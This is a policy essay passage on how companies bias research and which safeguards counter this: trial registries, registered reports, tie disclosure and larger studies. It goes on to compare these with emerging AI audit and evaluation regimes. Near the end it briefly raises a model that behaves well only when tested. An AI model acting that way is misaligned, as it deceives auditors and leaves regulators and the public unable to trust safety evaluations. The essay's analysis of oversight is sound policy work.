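Registries work only if people use them. According to *Registration of published randomized trials*, the share of published trials that were registered rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015. ClinicalTrials.gov had more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, but the US reporting law does not apply to most of them, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. The law leaves out the earliest drug trials and studies of behavioural treatments, for example. A trial's registry entry and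 journal article may also disagree. In *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020) found at least one discrepancy in 74% of the late-stage trials they checked, all from high-impact journals.

The FDA (2026) reported that 29.6% of the trials that very probably had to post results had not done so. It sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials, some of them publicly funded. The law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day, so a year's delay could cost a sponsor $3.65 million. But in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, Al-Faruque (2026) found no record of any such fine in the previous five years. Lawyers who advise companies told him that some sponsors don't know about the duty or forget the deadline.

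Requiring companies to register trials and report the results can end biased production where officials enforce it, because a company can't quietly abandon a trial on a public list. The list also helps readers see what a company's pamphlet leaves out, which weakens selective sharing. But registration would not have stopped the makers of the heart drugs, who could have named the suppression of extra heartbeats as their main outcome and reported every result. It would not expose distraction either, since a company can register and publish every study of a rival cause.

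### Disclosure and plans made in advance

Disclosing a tie to a company warns readers and gives a public funder the information it needs to leave company-funded output out of its decisions, but it does not change a study's results. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* proposes that journals ask authors, reviewers and editors about their ties several times during publication, share a database of those ties and retract papers whose authors hide them. These measures are cheap, and without them a rule to ignore company-funded output could backfire.

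Preregistration extends the trial registry to other research. Scientists post a dated plan of their hypotheses and analyses before doing a study. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and promises to publish the study whatever it finds. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports in psychology and neuroscience with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. The researchers rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and about the same for novelty and creativity. Registered reports also tend to contain fewer positive findings, which we would expect if ordinary journals leave out disappointing results.

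A journal's promise to publish removes the main opportunity for biased production only if the journal makes it before anyone has seen the results. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* points out that a technology company often already holds the data, so it can analyse them in private and then decide whether to invite academics to submit a registered report.

Suppose a product does harm, and any one reasonable analysis of the company's data has an 80% chance of detecting it. If the company tries ten analyses with independent errors, the chance that at least one misses the harm is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The company can then submit that analysis as its plan, and if the journal approves it, readers get a peer-reviewed finding of no harm from a study with a published plan. Analyses of the same data usually agree more than this, so the real risk is lower. A journal could remove this extra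 risk by requiring data collected after it approves the plan, because the chosen analysis would then have its usual 80% chance of detecting the harm.

Collecting new data does not help if a study's design is unlikely to find harm. Many experiments on social media ask people to stop using a platform for a few weeks. If the platform causes depression or extremism over years of use, a short break may not reverse the effect, and the experiment could miss it even if the researchers follow their plan exactly. Researchers also depart from their plans. One of the studies of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election disclosed about three dozen changes.

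These reforms can also put independent researchers at a disadvantage. Outsiders often have to reanalyse old data, and some advocates of preregistration consider it unsuitable for such data. A company that can run new experiments on millions of users can meet the standard more easily, so its work may look more rigorous. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* suggests that journals instead require independent ethics approval for company experiments, a requirement they now often waive. Besides protecting participants, the approvals could show how many studies companies begin but never publish.

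### Larger studies and more sources

Larger studies work best against selective sharing. In the earlier example with 20 ten-patient studies, a policy maker who followed ten scientists gained 10 net successes a round and lost 15.8 to the propagandist. If the same 200 patients were split between two 100-patient studies and she followed only one, she would still gain 10 but lose only about 1.6.

The newer antidepressant trials fit this pattern. Their median size was about 440 patients, compared with about 148 for the older ones, and journals exaggerated the drugs' effect half as much. The larger trials may explain part of this improvement, along with the registration rules.

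One large trial follows a single protocol, so if the researchers choose a misleading measure, it affects the data from every patient. Ten small trials might have used several measures, and disagreement among them could have exposed the error. Large studies are therefore safest when a field has already tested its method against the outcome that people care about.

Following more scientists also helps against selective sharing, but it does little against biased production unless the extra studies outweigh those the company publishes. Against industrial selection, it may only add more researchers who use the same method.

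| Safeguard | Selective sharing | Biased production | Industrial selection | Industrial distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public grants that reward all output | Worse if they pay for many small studies | Diluted | Worse | Weaker if they fund the neglected cause |
| Public grants that ignore company-funded output | Worse if they pay for many small studies | Diluted | Weaker if the funder knows of most ties | Weaker if they fund the neglected cause |
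| Grants by lottery | Worse if they pay for many small studies | Diluted | Weaker | Little effect |
| Registration with compulsory results | Easier to spot | Stopped where officials enforce it | No effect | No effect |
| Disclosure of ties | Warns readers | Warns readers | Warns readers, except about unpaid users of the method | Warns readers |
| Registered reports | Little effect | Stopped if nobody has seen the data | No effect | No effect |
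| Fewer, larger studies | Mostly stopped | Weaker | No effect | No effect |
| Consulting more scientists | Weaker, or stopped if the reader sees everything | Diluted | Little effect | Weaker if they study other causes |

Countering distraction requires estimating how much each cause contributes to a harm. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* proposes an international panel on information technology, similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which regularly assesses the whole literature. If the panel had to compare causes, it could correct the false impression of their relative importance that distraction relies on. But it would inherit any method that a company had helped to spread, and its members would need to disclose their own ties to companies.

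### What exists for AI companies

The new arrangements for AI mostly determine who may inspect a company's models and what the company must report about them. Most of these arrangements might not cover a study that a company ran but never published.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. An evaluator who works there and has access to internal tools could come across an unpublished study that outsiders would not hear of. Whether the public learned of it would depend on the terms of the arrangement. According to CNBC, Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

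On 29 September President Trump presented a one-page accord, which executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they voluntarily promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator to assess their safety practices. Trump called the accord "morally binding". An auditor might find an unpublished study, but only if the company chose to hand it over, and the public would hear of it only if the company let the auditor report it.

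California went further in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that draw on a proposal by the nonprofit Fathom for independent verification organisations. Under the proposal, the government would license private bodies to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria, partly to keep the evaluators from becoming beholden to the companies. One law sets up a framework for these organisations, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors. A Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced a federal bill with a similar provision in July.

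A registry of auditors lists who is qualified to check a company but, unlike a trial registry, doesn't show the public which studies to ask about. An auditor would expose an unpublished study only by comparing the company's public claims with its full internal records and publishing the result. Illinois's audit law would therefore expose unpublished studies only if auditors do both.

California's older law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar aims. These duties could lead developers to disclose some unpublished findings about catastrophic risk. They would probably not cover a study finding that heavy chatbot use worsens depression, or a paper on lost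 jobs, because neither counts as an incident or a catastrophe under these laws.

The European Union's powers come closest to revealing an unpublished study. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from companies that make general-purpose models, and can test the models itself. The EU's Code of Practice also sets out cases in which a model needs an independent assessment (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). An official could therefore ask a company for its studies of a particular risk. But the official has to think to ask, the request must concern whether the company is obeying the Act, and the public may never see the answer.

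Koivula and Tlaie take as their model the German inspection associations that formed after a brewery's steam boiler exploded in 1865. Boiler inspectors know which faults cause explosions, but Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure the results of tests on AI models apply much beyond the test settings. If a licence depends on passing such tests, a company could meet every requirement with a model that behaves well only when tested, just as the heart drugs met the FDA's standard by suppressing extra beats. Audits therefore do little against industrial selection, and they could give a favoured method official status.

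*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* suggests something closer to a trial registry, in which governments could require technology companies to disclose what experiments they run on people, even if the results stay private. For AI, an entry might name the model, the risk tested and the date, which would reveal few secrets. It would be hard to decide what counts as a study, because AI companies test their models constantly. A workable rule might cover studies of harm to users and any safety test whose result the company publicises. For publicised tests, the rule would have to cover every version of the model that the company tried, or the company could still publish only the luckiest score.

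Even a list of studies without their results would help, because readers who know that a study took place can learn from a company's silence about it. In the earlier example, a company was known to have run ten studies, and its silence multiplied a reader's odds that the new treatment was better by a factor of 54. But if companies also fail to report 30% of the time for unrelated reasons, such as a missed deadline, the factor falls to 1.1, because the reader can't tell why a result is missing. A list of AI companies' studies would therefore need deadlines and a regulator that actually fines companies for missing them, which the FDA has not managed to do for drug trials.
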